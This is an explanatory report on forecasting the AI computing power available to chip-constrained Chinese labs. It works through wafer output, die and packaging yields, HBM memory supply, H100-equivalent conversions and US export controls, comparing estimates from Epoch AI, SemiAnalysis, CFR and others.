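# Forecasting the Computing Power of Chip-Constrained AI Labs from Wafer Output, Yields, Memory and Tool Imports

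## What is being forecast, and how an AI chip reaches a lab

AI developers build and run their models on specialized processors, usually thousands of them wired together, which provide computing power, or "compute". Developers need compute both for training, which adjusts billions of numbers inside a model until it performs well, and for inference, which is running the finished model for users. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the best AI chips and the machines that make them. Chinese developers rely on chips they buy within the rules, smuggled chips, chips they rent in other countries and chips made by Chinese companies.

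No one publishes the total, so analysts estimate it, and project it some years ahead, from indirect evidence: how many silicon wafers a factory processes, what share of the chips work, how much memory the market can supply, and which chipmaking tools a country has imported. Their estimates are used in the debate over whether export controls work, and they depend a good deal on what each analyst chose to count.

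The Chinese developers mentioned most often are DeepSeek, a startup in Hangzhou; Seed, the AI research arm of TikTok's owner ByteDance; Qwen, the model family of the e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba; Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models; and Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee in April that export controls and a shortage of capital hold such labs back. Alibaba plans to invest a little over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Capital matters to a forecaster because a lab short of money would not buy every chip that a looser rule allowed.

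Few labs disclose their hardware. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* covers the 4,000 most-downloaded open models as of May 2026 and reports that, among the notable labs, only Zhipu had documented training on Huawei's Ascend chips. Most forecasts are therefore for China as a whole. A national total overstates what any one lab can use. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) describes a supply of Chinese chips scattered across dozens of developers.

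### Three ways of losing ground

People who disagree about whether Chinese labs are losing ground often have different quantities in mind: the change in a lab's compute, in its share of the world's compute, or in the gap between its models and the best ones.

Suppose a lab has 10 units of compute in a world that has 100. A year later, the lab has 20 and the world has 250. The lab has doubled its compute, but its share of the total has fallen from 10 to 8 percent. If both keep growing at those rates, three years after the start the lab will have eight times its original compute and a share of about 5 percent.

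This example uses the world's actual growth rate. According to *AI chips*, a dataset from the research institute Epoch AI, the compute sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so any buyer or maker that only doubles its volume each year loses share.

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, is in roughly this position. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, assumed very generously that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Even then, their combined computing power would equal only 5 percent of Nvidia's output in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Epoch AI, in a study last updated in September 2026, expects Huawei to make fewer chips in 2026, 1.5 million, up from 800,000 in 2025, but still puts their computing power at a little under 4 percent of Nvidia's.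 The short version of that study, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), calculates that Huawei will make a quarter as many chips as Nvidia in 2026, each with about a seventh of the performance, for roughly 1/25 of Nvidia's computing power.

Compute figures alone are not enough to judge whether Chinese models are falling behind. Chan estimated that the best Chinese models were several months or more behind the best American ones, a short lag given the size of the gap in chip output. Chan attributed this to a mixture of smuggled chips, compute rented overseas, more efficient models and distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A count of Chinese factory output leaves out the smuggled and rented compute. Efficiency and distillation reduce the compute needed for a given result, so they can keep the lag steady while China's share falls.

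### From wafer to data center

Huawei and Nvidia design their chips and leave most of the manufacturing to others, although SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* notes that Huawei is also building its own factories. Manufacturing starts with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. A lithography machine uses light to project the circuit pattern onto it, layer by layer. The newest machines use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's processors, has EUV machines, but SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes Huawei's, cannot buy them. SMIC uses older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines and exposes the same layer several times to get fine enough lines. Each extra pass takes machine time and can introduce errors, and the resulting pattern is still coarser than with EUV. Epoch AI puts SMIC's best mass-production process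 at 113 million transistors per square millimeter, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin chips reaches about 224 million.

The next step is to cut the wafer into dies. A single processor die can measure at most about 850 square millimeters, and the larger it is, the more likely it is to contain a fatal flaw. Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, had two processor dies of about 665 square millimeters each, many of them reportedly from TSMC. The Ascend 950, which relies far more on SMIC, has two of about 400 square millimeters each. Epoch AI infers from the design that Huawei shrank the dies to protect its yield, the share of dies that work, though Huawei has not explained the choice.

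Memory comes from other factories. Designers place high-bandwidth memory (HBM) right beside an AI chip's processor so that the processor spends less time waiting for data. HBM consists of stacked dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. Nvidia buys it from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and from Micron in the United States. HBM is scarce in China because US rules now block foreign supplies and domestic production is only starting, first at CXMT and then at the smaller XMC. For the 950PR, one of two versions of the Ascend 950, Huawei has apparently settled for something close to LPDDR, the cheaper and slower memory common in phones.

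Packaging joins the processor dies and memory stacks on an interposer, typically a slab of silicon with very dense wiring that carries data between them. A Blackwell chip, from the Nvidia generation before Rubin, combines two large processor dies with eight stacks of HBM. Packaging has its own yield, and a failure wastes working dies and memory, so failures cost more in larger packages. TSMC does much of this work for Nvidia, while Huawei depends on Chinese packaging firms.

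The finished chips go into servers and the servers into racks. Nvidia links 72 chips in one rack so that each can communicate with any other at full speed. Huawei compensates for weaker chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix system connects 384 Ascends across 16 racks, and the company plans groups of 8,192. Epoch AI allows five months in its production model from the start of a wafer to a finished Ascend. Installation takes more time, so a wafer that SMIC starts in the autumn adds nothing to a lab's compute until the following year.

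Since a finished chip needs every part, the scarcest part limits how many can be made. A country with enough processor dies for 2 million chips and enough HBM for 1 million can make 1 million chips of that design, and another die factory would not raise that number. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* recommends tracking parts separately, partly because chips can differ greatly in how much memory, packaging and processor capacity they need, and a count of finished chips doesn't show which of these has run short. Analysts disagree about which part is scarcest in China. Chan named SMIC's capacity to make advanced processors as the main near-term bottleneck, while Epoch AI named HBM five months later. If a forecaster tracks the wrong part, even accurate data on it may not show how many chips can be made.

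### Counting in H100s

AI chips vary so much in computing power that simply counting them is misleading. China accounts for about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only about 10 percent of their computing power, according to Epoch AI data reported in October by 何 (2026) in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*.

The usual remedy is to convert chip counts into equivalent numbers of a reference chip, Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database divides a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies by the number of chips to get H100-equivalents (H100e). In *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, You, Somala and Edelman (2025) convert the roughly 600,000 Ascend 910Cs of 2025 into 460,000 H100e, or about 0.77 each. Huawei has not published the 910C's 8-bit speed, so they assumed it was twice the 16-bit speed.

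Some forecasts use Nvidia's newer B300 as the unit instead. On the specifications that Blablová and Rahman list, a B300 performs about 2.5 times as many 16-bit operations per second as an H100, so one million H100e equals 400,000 B300-equivalents. The factor changes with the number format. The B300 is especially fast on 4-bit numbers, and Epoch AI's Huawei study rates chips by "total processing performance", which multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each. A B300 reaches 13.5 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second and an H100 about 2 quadrillion 8-bit ones. The products are 54 and 16 quadrillion, a factor of about 3.4. One million H100e then equals about 300,000 B300-equivalents, so the choice of number format alone can make two forecasts differ by a third.

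Chips also need memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and processor, and they rank differently by bandwidth than by arithmetic speed. The figures below come from Blablová and Rahman, except those for the 950DT (the version of the Ascend 950 with HBM), which come from Epoch AI.

| Chip | Arithmetic speed (H100 = 1) | Memory bandwidth (H100 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
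| Nvidia B300 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 0.5 | 1.2 |

Huawei's 950DT has a fifth of the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's B300 and half its memory bandwidth. Memory has improved more slowly than processors, so a company that is several years behind has less catching up to do in memory. The gap in national totals is also smaller when measured by bandwidth. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese-made HBM, Nvidia would produce nearly 200 times as much compute as Huawei in 2026 by arithmetic speed and 71 times as much by bandwidth.

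Which figure to use depends on the task. Arithmetic speed tends to limit training and the reading of a user's prompt. Memory bandwidth usually limits the writing of the answer, because the chip must repeatedly fetch the model's parameters from memory. Nvidia's H20, a chip for the Chinese market, is slow at arithmetic but has high bandwidth. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate from a newsletter on Chinese technology, counts about 1.5 million H20s sold to China as only 224,000 H100e, but judges each H20 arguably better than an H100 at inference.

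H100e can also err in the other direction, because it leaves out software and the links between chips. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* imagines two countries with 2 million H100e each, one with 1.55 million mostly strong chips and the other with about 7 million mostly weak ones. It argues that only the first could train a leading model, because the second's chips would spend too much time waiting for one another. At least one real case points the same way. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips with Huawei engineers on hand, could not complete a run and, by Epoch AI's account, went back to Nvidia.

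### Stock, flow and ownership

Factory data measure the flow of compute that a maker adds in a quarter or a year, while a lab works with the stock of everything installed so far. When sales grow 2.5-fold a year, the latest year's chips make up about 60 percent of all chips ever sold, so an error in this year's production estimate soon causes an error in the estimate of the stock. A country's share of the flow still differs from its share of the stock. For example, the United States has received 72 percent of the world's new AI compute since 2022, but 78 percent in the first half of 2026.

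Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* distinguishes the compute a developer uses from the compute it owns. This distinction matters because OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their compute from cloud companies. Chinese labs also rent compute, partly from data centers outside China, where export rules have allowed stronger chips.

Such definitions explain most of the disagreement among published figures for China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies at just over 5 percent of world AI compute at the end of 2025, counting chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei but not smuggled or rented ones. ChinaTalk estimates about 2.8 million H100e, or 14 percent of a world total of 20 million. Legal imports and Huawei's chips account for about 1.2 million H100e of this, or 6 percent. Other Chinese makers and smuggled chips bring the total to 1.8 million,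 or 9 percent, and compute rented abroad adds the remaining million. The 6 percent figure is close to Epoch AI's but does not independently confirm it, because ChinaTalk took its import and Huawei figures from Epoch AI. The rented compute is the least certain part, with a range from 600,000 to 1.8 million H100e.

### The export rules that forecasts must track

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes most of the export rules. Two restrictions from the first Trump administration still shape the later rules. One kept ASML's EUV machines out of China, and the other stopped TSMC from making Huawei's chips. The later changes are listed below.

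- October 2022: BIS restricted exports to China of advanced chipmaking tools and of AI chips above certain limits on arithmetic speed and network bandwidth. Nvidia could no longer sell its A100 there and brought out the A800 and H800, with slower links between chips and little else changed.
- October 2023: BIS tightened the limits and stopped the A800 and H800. Nvidia responded with the H20.
- December 2024: The controls reached HBM. By the time they took effect, Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks, on Epoch AI's estimate.
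- April to July 2025: The Commerce Department required a license for the H20 in April, which froze Chinese orders. In July Nvidia announced that it would receive licenses after all.
- January 2026: A new licensing policy opened a route to China for the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. A presidential proclamation put a 25 percent tariff on the chips concerned, as Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* records.
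- November 19, 2026: An interim final rule, in force since that day, extended the controls to remote access. BIS (2026) gave the aim as preventing companies from getting around the chip restrictions through data centers in third countries.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains the November rule, which applies to the chips, not to the rental contract. An exporter needs a license if it knows that the chips will go into a data center that provides more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Linked data centers count as one. An H100 rates about 16,000 units, so the threshold equals about 750 H100s, far fewer than leading labs use in their clusters. The rule also requires licenses for advanced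 chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying US-owned buyers. It formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that BIS had declined to enforce.

Data centers that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. BIS is taking comments until January 19 and may still revise the text. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), a research note from December 2, describes US policy as balanced between deal-making with China and strict enforcement, with a middle path most likely. The largest item in ChinaTalk's estimate, roughly a million H100e of rented compute, now depends heavily on how BIS handles the license applications.

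## Production models: turning wafers and memory into a compute forecast

A production model estimates how many AI chips a company or country can finish in a year from the parts it can get, then multiplies that number by the performance of each chip. In its simplest form it has three lines:

Good dies = wafers started × dies per wafer × die yield

Finished chips = packaging yield × the smaller of (good dies ÷ dies per chip) and (memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

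Compute = finished chips × performance per chip

The arithmetic is easy, but nearly every input is an estimate. Some inputs matter much more than others, because the second line depends only on the part in shortest supply.

### A worked example

*Where will China get its compute in 2026?* (Grunewald 2026, The Substrate) forecast how much AI compute China would acquire that year. Its inputs for Huawei's Ascend 910C show how the formula behaves.

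The calculation starts with 60,000 advanced wafers a month, SemiAnalysis' conservative figure for SMIC's capacity in 2026. It assumes that Huawei gets 75 percent of them and uses half of its share for AI chips, which leaves 22,500 wafers a month, or 270,000 a year. A standard 300-millimeter wafer has room for about 80 complete dies of 666 square millimeters, so a year's wafers hold 21.6 million dies. At a mean yield of about 47 percent, roughly 10 million of them work. Each 910C needs two, so Huawei has enough for 5 million chips.

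A forecast based on memory is very different. Each 910C needs eight stacks of HBM, and Grunewald puts supply at either 2 million or 7 million stacks, enough for 250,000 or 875,000 chips. At a packaging yield of 70 percent, Huawei would finish 175,000 chips in the low case and about 610,000 in the high case.

Memory is therefore the binding constraint by a wide margin. Even in the high case, Huawei needs only 1.75 million of its 10 million good dies. It would finish the same number of chips if its wafer supply doubled or fell by four-fifths.

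SemiAnalysis had reached the same conclusion in September 2025. It expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, and calculated that Huawei could make more than 5 million with enough memory. Grunewald's wafer figure and his lower memory figure match SemiAnalysis', so the agreement is not independent evidence. Their chip counts from the same 2 million stacks still differ, apparently because SemiAnalysis does not subtract packaging failures.

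### Ranges instead of single numbers

Grunewald runs the calculation as a Monte Carlo simulation to account for uncertain inputs. He gives each of these inputs a range of values, some more likely than others. A computer picks a random value for each one, calculates the result, and repeats this many times. The median forecast is the middle result, and the 90 percent interval is the range containing the central 90 percent of results.

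A simulation also avoids the error that comes from putting averages into a formula that takes the smaller of two supplies. Suppose a country has enough dies for either 1 million or 3 million chips, with equal odds, and the same is true of its memory, independently. Both supplies average 2 million, so a calculation with averages gives 2 million chips. But the country can make 3 million only if both supplies are high, which happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise it makes 1 million, so the true average is 1.5 million. For Huawei in 2026 the correction is small, because memory is almost always the scarcer part. It would be larger in a year when the two supplies are close.

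Chinese factories are only one of four supply routes in Grunewald's forecast. He expected China to acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, with a 90 percent interval of 150,000 to 600,000. Legally imported Nvidia H200s make up about 60 percent of the total, and Ascends made in China about 25 percent. The rest is smuggled chips and Ascends that foreign factories make illegally for Huawei through proxies. He left out rented chips because the Chinese companies using them do not own them.

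The medians for the four routes need not add up to the median for the total. If two smuggling networks each have a 60 percent chance of delivering nothing and a 40 percent chance of delivering 100,000 chips, the median for each is zero. But if they succeed or fail independently, both fail only 36 percent of the time, so the median for the two together is 100,000. Averages do add up, in this case to 80,000 chips, with 40,000 from each network. Medians generally don't when the distributions are lopsided. Distributions for supply routes tend to be lopsided because a route cannot deliver fewer than zero chips but can deliver several times more than expected.

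The production formula determines only about a quarter of Grunewald's total, so better data on wafers and memory would narrow his range only a little. The largest route, H200 imports, depends on whether the US and Chinese governments allow the shipments. *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026), an August note from the market research firm TrendForce, described successful H200 shipments into China as still highly uncertain. If none arrived and the other routes were unchanged, Grunewald's total would drop to about 130,000 B300-equivalents, and Ascends made in China would account for more than 60 percent of it.

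The number of smuggled and proxy-made chips is also uncertain. His forecast for the year includes roughly 120,000 H100e of them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates all smuggling through 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e.

### Epoch AI's count for 2026

Epoch AI's September 2026 model covers only Huawei and starts from memory. It lists each kind of memory Huawei can get, matches it to the Ascend version that can use it, and counts the resulting chips. For example, it assigns the older 16-gigabyte stacks that Chinese firms stockpiled to the 910C, because the 950DT takes four 24-gigabyte stacks.

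| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory similar to LPDDR, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled HBM, stretched by HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

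The chip counts and the total of 880,000 H100e come from Epoch AI. The other figures in the last column are the chip counts multiplied by about 0.5 H100e for either version of the 950 and 0.8 for the 910C.

Half of the chips in this count are 950PRs. Epoch AI took their number, 750,000, from press coverage of Huawei's plans rather than deriving it from wafers or memory. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* gives the figure as a production target, with full-scale shipments only in the second half of the year. Epoch AI also notes that its total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. The match is weaker support than it seems, because half of Epoch AI's total is itself a Huawei target.

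Only the 240,000 950DTs in the third row depend on Chinese-made HBM, and that number may be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume yet, although Huawei was shipping HBM from a source it had not named.

Epoch AI and Grunewald agree that memory is the bottleneck, but their estimates of Huawei's 2026 output differ widely. Grunewald's 25 percent share for Ascends made in China equals about 200,000 H100e if a B300 counts as 2.5 H100s, and Epoch AI's figure is more than four times as high. A calculation that assumes eight HBM stacks per chip misses much of the output because it is based on Huawei's older chip design. It leaves out the 950PR, which needs no HBM stacks and supplies over 40 percent of the compute in Epoch AI's count.

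Epoch AI expects 5.9 million Nvidia chips in 2026, totaling 23 million H100e. That averages 3.9 H100e per Nvidia chip, compared with about 0.6 per Ascend.

The evidence for Nvidia's volumes is better than for Huawei's. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's past sales by dividing its revenue by the price of each chip, and could check the results against a statement by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about sales outside China through October 2025. Epoch AI estimated 4.3 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, while Huang gave 4 million. It estimated 2.5 million Blackwell chips, while Huang's figure worked out to 3 million. The method was therefore off by about 8 percent for Hopper and 15 percent for Blackwell. Huawei has made no such disclosure, so Epoch AI combines the estimates of outside analysts, who may share the same errors.

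### Exit rates and the five-month lag

The stockpile behind the 910Cs will soon run out. To estimate the output Huawei could sustain without it, Epoch AI ran a separate calculation that counts only HBM from CXMT and XMC. It uses SemiAnalysis' figures for the wafers CXMT devotes to HBM each month. SemiAnalysis puts the number at 5,000 for late 2025 and forecasts 30,000 for 2026, 55,000 for 2027 and 100,000 for 2028. In this calculation, Huawei gets 75 percent of CXMT's HBM in 2026 but 65 percent in 2028, as other Chinese chip designers compete for it. XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei.

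Epoch AI treats the annual figures as exit rates, meaning capacity at the end of the year, and applies its five-month lag between wafer and finished chip. Both choices have a large effect when a factory is growing sixfold in a year.

At 30,000 wafers a month throughout 2026, CXMT would start 360,000 wafers. If its HBM capacity instead climbs in a straight line from zero at the beginning of 2025 to 5,000 wafers a month at the end of that year and 30,000 at the end of 2026, it starts only 210,000 wafers in 2026. Assuming production takes five months, the chips that Huawei finishes in 2026 use wafers that CXMT started between August 2025 and July 2026, or only about 106,000 wafers. The straight line is a simplification, but the drop is close to the one in Epoch AI's model, where accounting for both the ramp and the production time cuts the 2026 estimate by a factor of four. If production took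 eight months, the usable wafers would fall to about 63,000.

With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output would rise to around 1 million H100e a year by 2028. Nvidia's would rise to nearly 100 million over the same period, so Huawei's would remain at about 1 percent of Nvidia's or less. Epoch AI's ranges are wide, but even at their extremes Nvidia would make more than 20 times as much compute as Huawei. The model assumes that memory remains the scarcest part through 2028. If Huawei ran short of processor dies or packaging first, the estimates would be upper limits.

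Epoch AI's scenario for 2030 is deliberately optimistic. Some estimates put China's capacity for all DRAM at 1.4 million wafers a month by the end of that year. Epoch AI assumes 2 million, with 30 percent going to HBM, or 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. It also assumes that Huawei makes only the Ascend 980, which has no specifications yet, and that this chip has eight times the arithmetic speed of the 950. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. Nvidia would still make about seven times as much even if it stopped growing in 2028.

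That scenario requires Huawei's output from Chinese HBM to grow at least a hundredfold in four years. More wafers would account for a factor of 18. The 980 would be eight times as fast as the 96-gigabyte 950DT with four times the memory, so each gigabyte would provide twice the compute, bringing the total to a factor of 36. The rest would have to come from better yields and from a slower ramp, which would bring the year's output closer to what year-end capacity implies. Epoch AI calls the calculation far rougher than its other estimates.

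### Memory and compute per gigabyte

Total compute equals usable memory multiplied by the compute that a designer pairs with each gigabyte. Usable memory is what remains after losses in making HBM stacks and fitting them into chips. Epoch AI uses this equation to split the lead Nvidia would have if Huawei had only Chinese HBM into those two factors.

| Nvidia's lead over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
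| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Compute per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total compute | nearly 200 times | about 100 times |
| Memory bandwidth per gigabyte | 0.96 times | 2.9 times |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71 times | 32 times |

In 2026, memory accounts for most of Nvidia's lead over Huawei in total compute. By 2028, CXMT and XMC have more capacity and better yields, and the memory gap shrinks to less than a sixth of its 2026 size. Nvidia's lead in total compute only halves, however, because its chips improve much faster than Huawei's. A forecast based only on Chinese memory production would therefore show Huawei catching up far more quickly than Epoch AI expects.

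The figure of 9 for compute per gigabyte depends heavily on the Rubin Ultra, a chip that Nvidia has not finished. Epoch AI assumes 256 gigabytes of memory per chip. Early reports put it at a terabyte, while more recent ones mention as little as 192 gigabytes because memory has become scarce and expensive. If Nvidia had a fixed memory supply and made only Rubin Ultras, putting a terabyte in each would leave it with a quarter as many chips, and the hundredfold lead in 2028 would shrink to about 25-fold without any increase in Huawei's production.

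Huawei could also pair more compute with each gigabyte of memory. Each chip would then need more silicon, and Huawei could run short of SMIC's wafers instead of memory. The worked example has surplus dies partly because Huawei's chips use so much memory relative to their speed.

### How fast the chips are

The main evidence on future performance is the companies' own roadmaps. Huawei's 950 performs 2 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, about a seventh as many as Nvidia's B300. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead to reach about 17.5 times in 2027. The Council on Foreign Relations compared the roadmaps both companies published in 2025 and projected that Nvidia's lead would grow from about five times that year to 17 times by late 2027. The 2025 gap is smaller than the gap between the 950 and the B300 because Huawei's best chip that year was the 910C, which is faster than the 950 that followed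 it.

Huawei's lower prices narrow the gap somewhat. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000, so the B300 offers roughly 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar and the same bandwidth per dollar. The lower price matters most to a lab short of money, provided Huawei has chips to sell.

Huawei plans to double performance with each of its next two generations, the 960 and the 970. The 970, due in late 2028, would be Huawei's first chip to come close to Nvidia's B200, which dates from late 2024. But SMIC's next process should fit only about 20 percent more transistors into the same area, so Huawei has to get most of the fourfold gain from larger dies or more dies in each package. If nothing else about the design changed, it would need about 3.3 times as much silicon per chip. A forecast that uses the roadmap's faster speeds but keeps the old number of dies per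 wafer and per chip will overstate total computing power once wafers are scarce.

Stacking processor dies is another way to fit in more transistors. Huawei calls its version LogicFolding and is trying it on phone chips first. The first stacked Ascend is due in 2030. Nvidia is expected to stack dies in 2028, using a much denser process.

Release dates can also change. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, reported in September that Huawei had split the 960 into two versions and would release the training version three quarters early. The earlier release would raise the average speed of Huawei's chips in 2027 but would not ease the memory shortage. At the event where it announced the change, Huawei also admitted that supply could not keep up with demand.

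Specifications probably overstate the Ascends' performance. According to CFR, DeepSeek's researchers found that a 910C performed about 60 percent as well as an H100, compared with about 80 percent on paper. If the same shortfall applied to all of Huawei's chips, its 880,000 H100e in 2026 would fall to about 660,000. Epoch AI also suspects that the real gap is wider than it is on paper, because Nvidia's more mature software keeps more of each chip busy, but it does not adjust its figures for this.

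Linking many chips together helps Huawei's customers, but it adds nothing to total production. SemiAnalysis calculates in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* that 384 linked Ascend chips, each about a third as fast as a Blackwell chip, have almost double the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's 72-chip rack but use 4.1 times the power. Each system takes 384 chips from a small supply. CFR estimates that even if Huawei made 4 million chips in 2027, it could build fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems by then, while Nvidia would make almost 300,000 comparable racks.

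### Which inputs move the result most

Changing one input at a time in the worked example, starting from the case with 7 million stacks, shows how uneven their effects are.

| Change | Finished chips |
|---|---|
| None | 610,000 |
| Twice as many wafers | 610,000 |
| Half the die yield | 610,000 |
| Packaging yield of 80 percent instead of 70 | 700,000 |
| 2 million HBM stacks instead of 7 million | 175,000 |
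| Four stacks per chip instead of eight | 1.2 million |
| Enough memory for every good die | 3.5 million |

The number of memory stacks matters most among the ordinary supply estimates and is one of the least certain. Packaging yield has a modest effect whichever part is scarce. Die yield and wafer output have no effect until memory becomes much more plentiful.

The row with four stacks covers chips such as the 950DT. The same stacks would supply twice as many 950DTs as 910Cs, if they fitted, but a 950DT has only about five-eighths of the 910C's arithmetic speed, so compute would rise by only about a quarter. Stacks also differ in capacity, which is why Epoch AI's model tracks gigabytes as well.

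The last row applies to the 950PR. By accepting slower memory, Huawei can use dies that would otherwise sit in storage, so production again depends somewhat more on wafer supply. Wafer evidence may therefore matter more for estimating the total number of Ascends than the HBM figures alone suggest, though it matters less for the chips best suited to writing long answers, because those need fast memory.

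Better data on US companies would not remove all of this uncertainty. Epoch AI works backward from US designers' chip sales to the wafers and memory those chips must have used, but it still has to estimate die yields, dies per wafer and memory per chip from public specifications and analysts' reports.

Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's is much less sensitive to assumptions than its chip count is. CFR, which did not model wafers or memory, generously assumed that Huawei would make 2 million chips in 2026, equal to about 4 percent of Nvidia's compute. Halving the number of chips lowered that share only to somewhat under 3 percent. Epoch AI's range for 2026 goes no higher than 6 percent. Epoch AI also considers an extreme case for 2028 in which Huawei smuggles in ten times as much HBM as it gets from Chinese makers, at a cost of more than $40 billion. Huawei's output would then rise from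 just under 1 million H100e to about 11 million, which would make a huge difference to Chinese labs but would still be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's output that year.

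## Wafer output: evidence on how many advanced chips SMIC and Huawei can print

SMIC does not publish how many advanced wafers it can process. "Advanced" here means the 7-nanometer class or better, a name for a manufacturing generation, not the size of any part of the chip. Analysts estimate the number from SMIC's accounts, its equipment purchases, conversations with its suppliers and customers, press leaks, and chips that engineers take apart. Their estimates for late 2025 and early 2026 range from under 20,000 to about 50,000 wafers a month.

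### Accounts and tool counts

SMIC's published accounts combine its advanced and older chip businesses. Ma (2026), in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, reports record third-quarter revenue of $3.19 billion. Zhao Haijun, SMIC's co-chief executive, credited AI-related products such as power-control chips, specialty memory and controllers. *China's Top Two Foundries Hit Capacity Crunch* (TrendForce, 2026) explains that much of this demand is for older kinds of chip that support AI processors. AI demand can therefore raise SMIC's revenue even if SMIC makes no additional Ascend processors for Huawei.

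Spending on equipment is a little more informative. SMIC expects its depreciation to rise by about 30 percent in 2026, according to RYT9's *SMIC มองอุตสาหกรรม AI ยังอยู่ช่วงเริ่มต้น*, a Thai news report from November. Depreciation spreads the cost of machines over the years they are used, so a rise suggests that more machines are in service, but it doesn't show which lines they are on. Zhao also forecast early in the year that SMIC would add about 40,000 wafers of monthly capacity during 2026, measured in 300-millimeter wafers. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* predicted that much of that capacity would go to older kinds of chip.

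Counting machines is another way to estimate capacity. For example, a lithography machine that could make 100,000 exposures a month could process 2,500 wafers if each needed 40 exposures, but only 2,000 if each needed 50. But a production line needs many kinds of machine, and the scarcest kind limits its output. Zhao told investors that SMIC had bought some key equipment early but might not be able to form production lines with it in 2026, because the supporting equipment had not arrived. A count of purchased lithography machines would therefore have overstated SMIC's capacity.

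### Rival estimates

SemiAnalysis published the most widely used series in September 2025. The series covers only SMIC, and SemiAnalysis called it conservative. In early 2026, Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output to meet AI* gave a much lower figure for the whole country, citing two unnamed people. Bank estimates have mostly reached the public second-hand. Tom's Hardware quoted a UBS client note, and Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* relied on a snippet posted on social media.

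| Estimate | What it covers | Wafers a month |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometers and below | 45,000 at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026, 80,000 in 2027 |
| Nikkei Asia | China's output of "relatively advanced" chips | Under 20,000 in early 2026 |
| UBS | Several "advanced" factories | 30,000–50,000 in 2025, 50,000–60,000 or more in 2026 |
| Morgan Stanley | SMIC wafers mainly for Ascend | 7,000 in 2025 |

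Some of the disagreement is about definitions. Morgan Stanley's figure covers mostly one product, so it is compatible with any of the others. Tom's Hardware thinks UBS included factories at the older 22- and 28-nanometer generations. UBS also wrote of "capacity expansion", which could mean capacity added during the year. If so, the total would reach at least 80,000 by the end of 2026, well above SemiAnalysis' figure.

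The gap between SemiAnalysis and Nikkei Asia is harder to explain. SemiAnalysis counted capacity and Nikkei Asia counted output, but SMIC as a whole was using 93.7 percent of its capacity by the summer of 2026. Idle machines could explain why Nikkei Asia's figure is less than half of SemiAnalysis' only if SMIC used its advanced lines far less than its other lines. The gap affects how plausible China's plans look. Nikkei Asia's sources described a target of 100,000 wafers within one to two years, which would be five times their starting figure but only about twice SemiAnalysis'.

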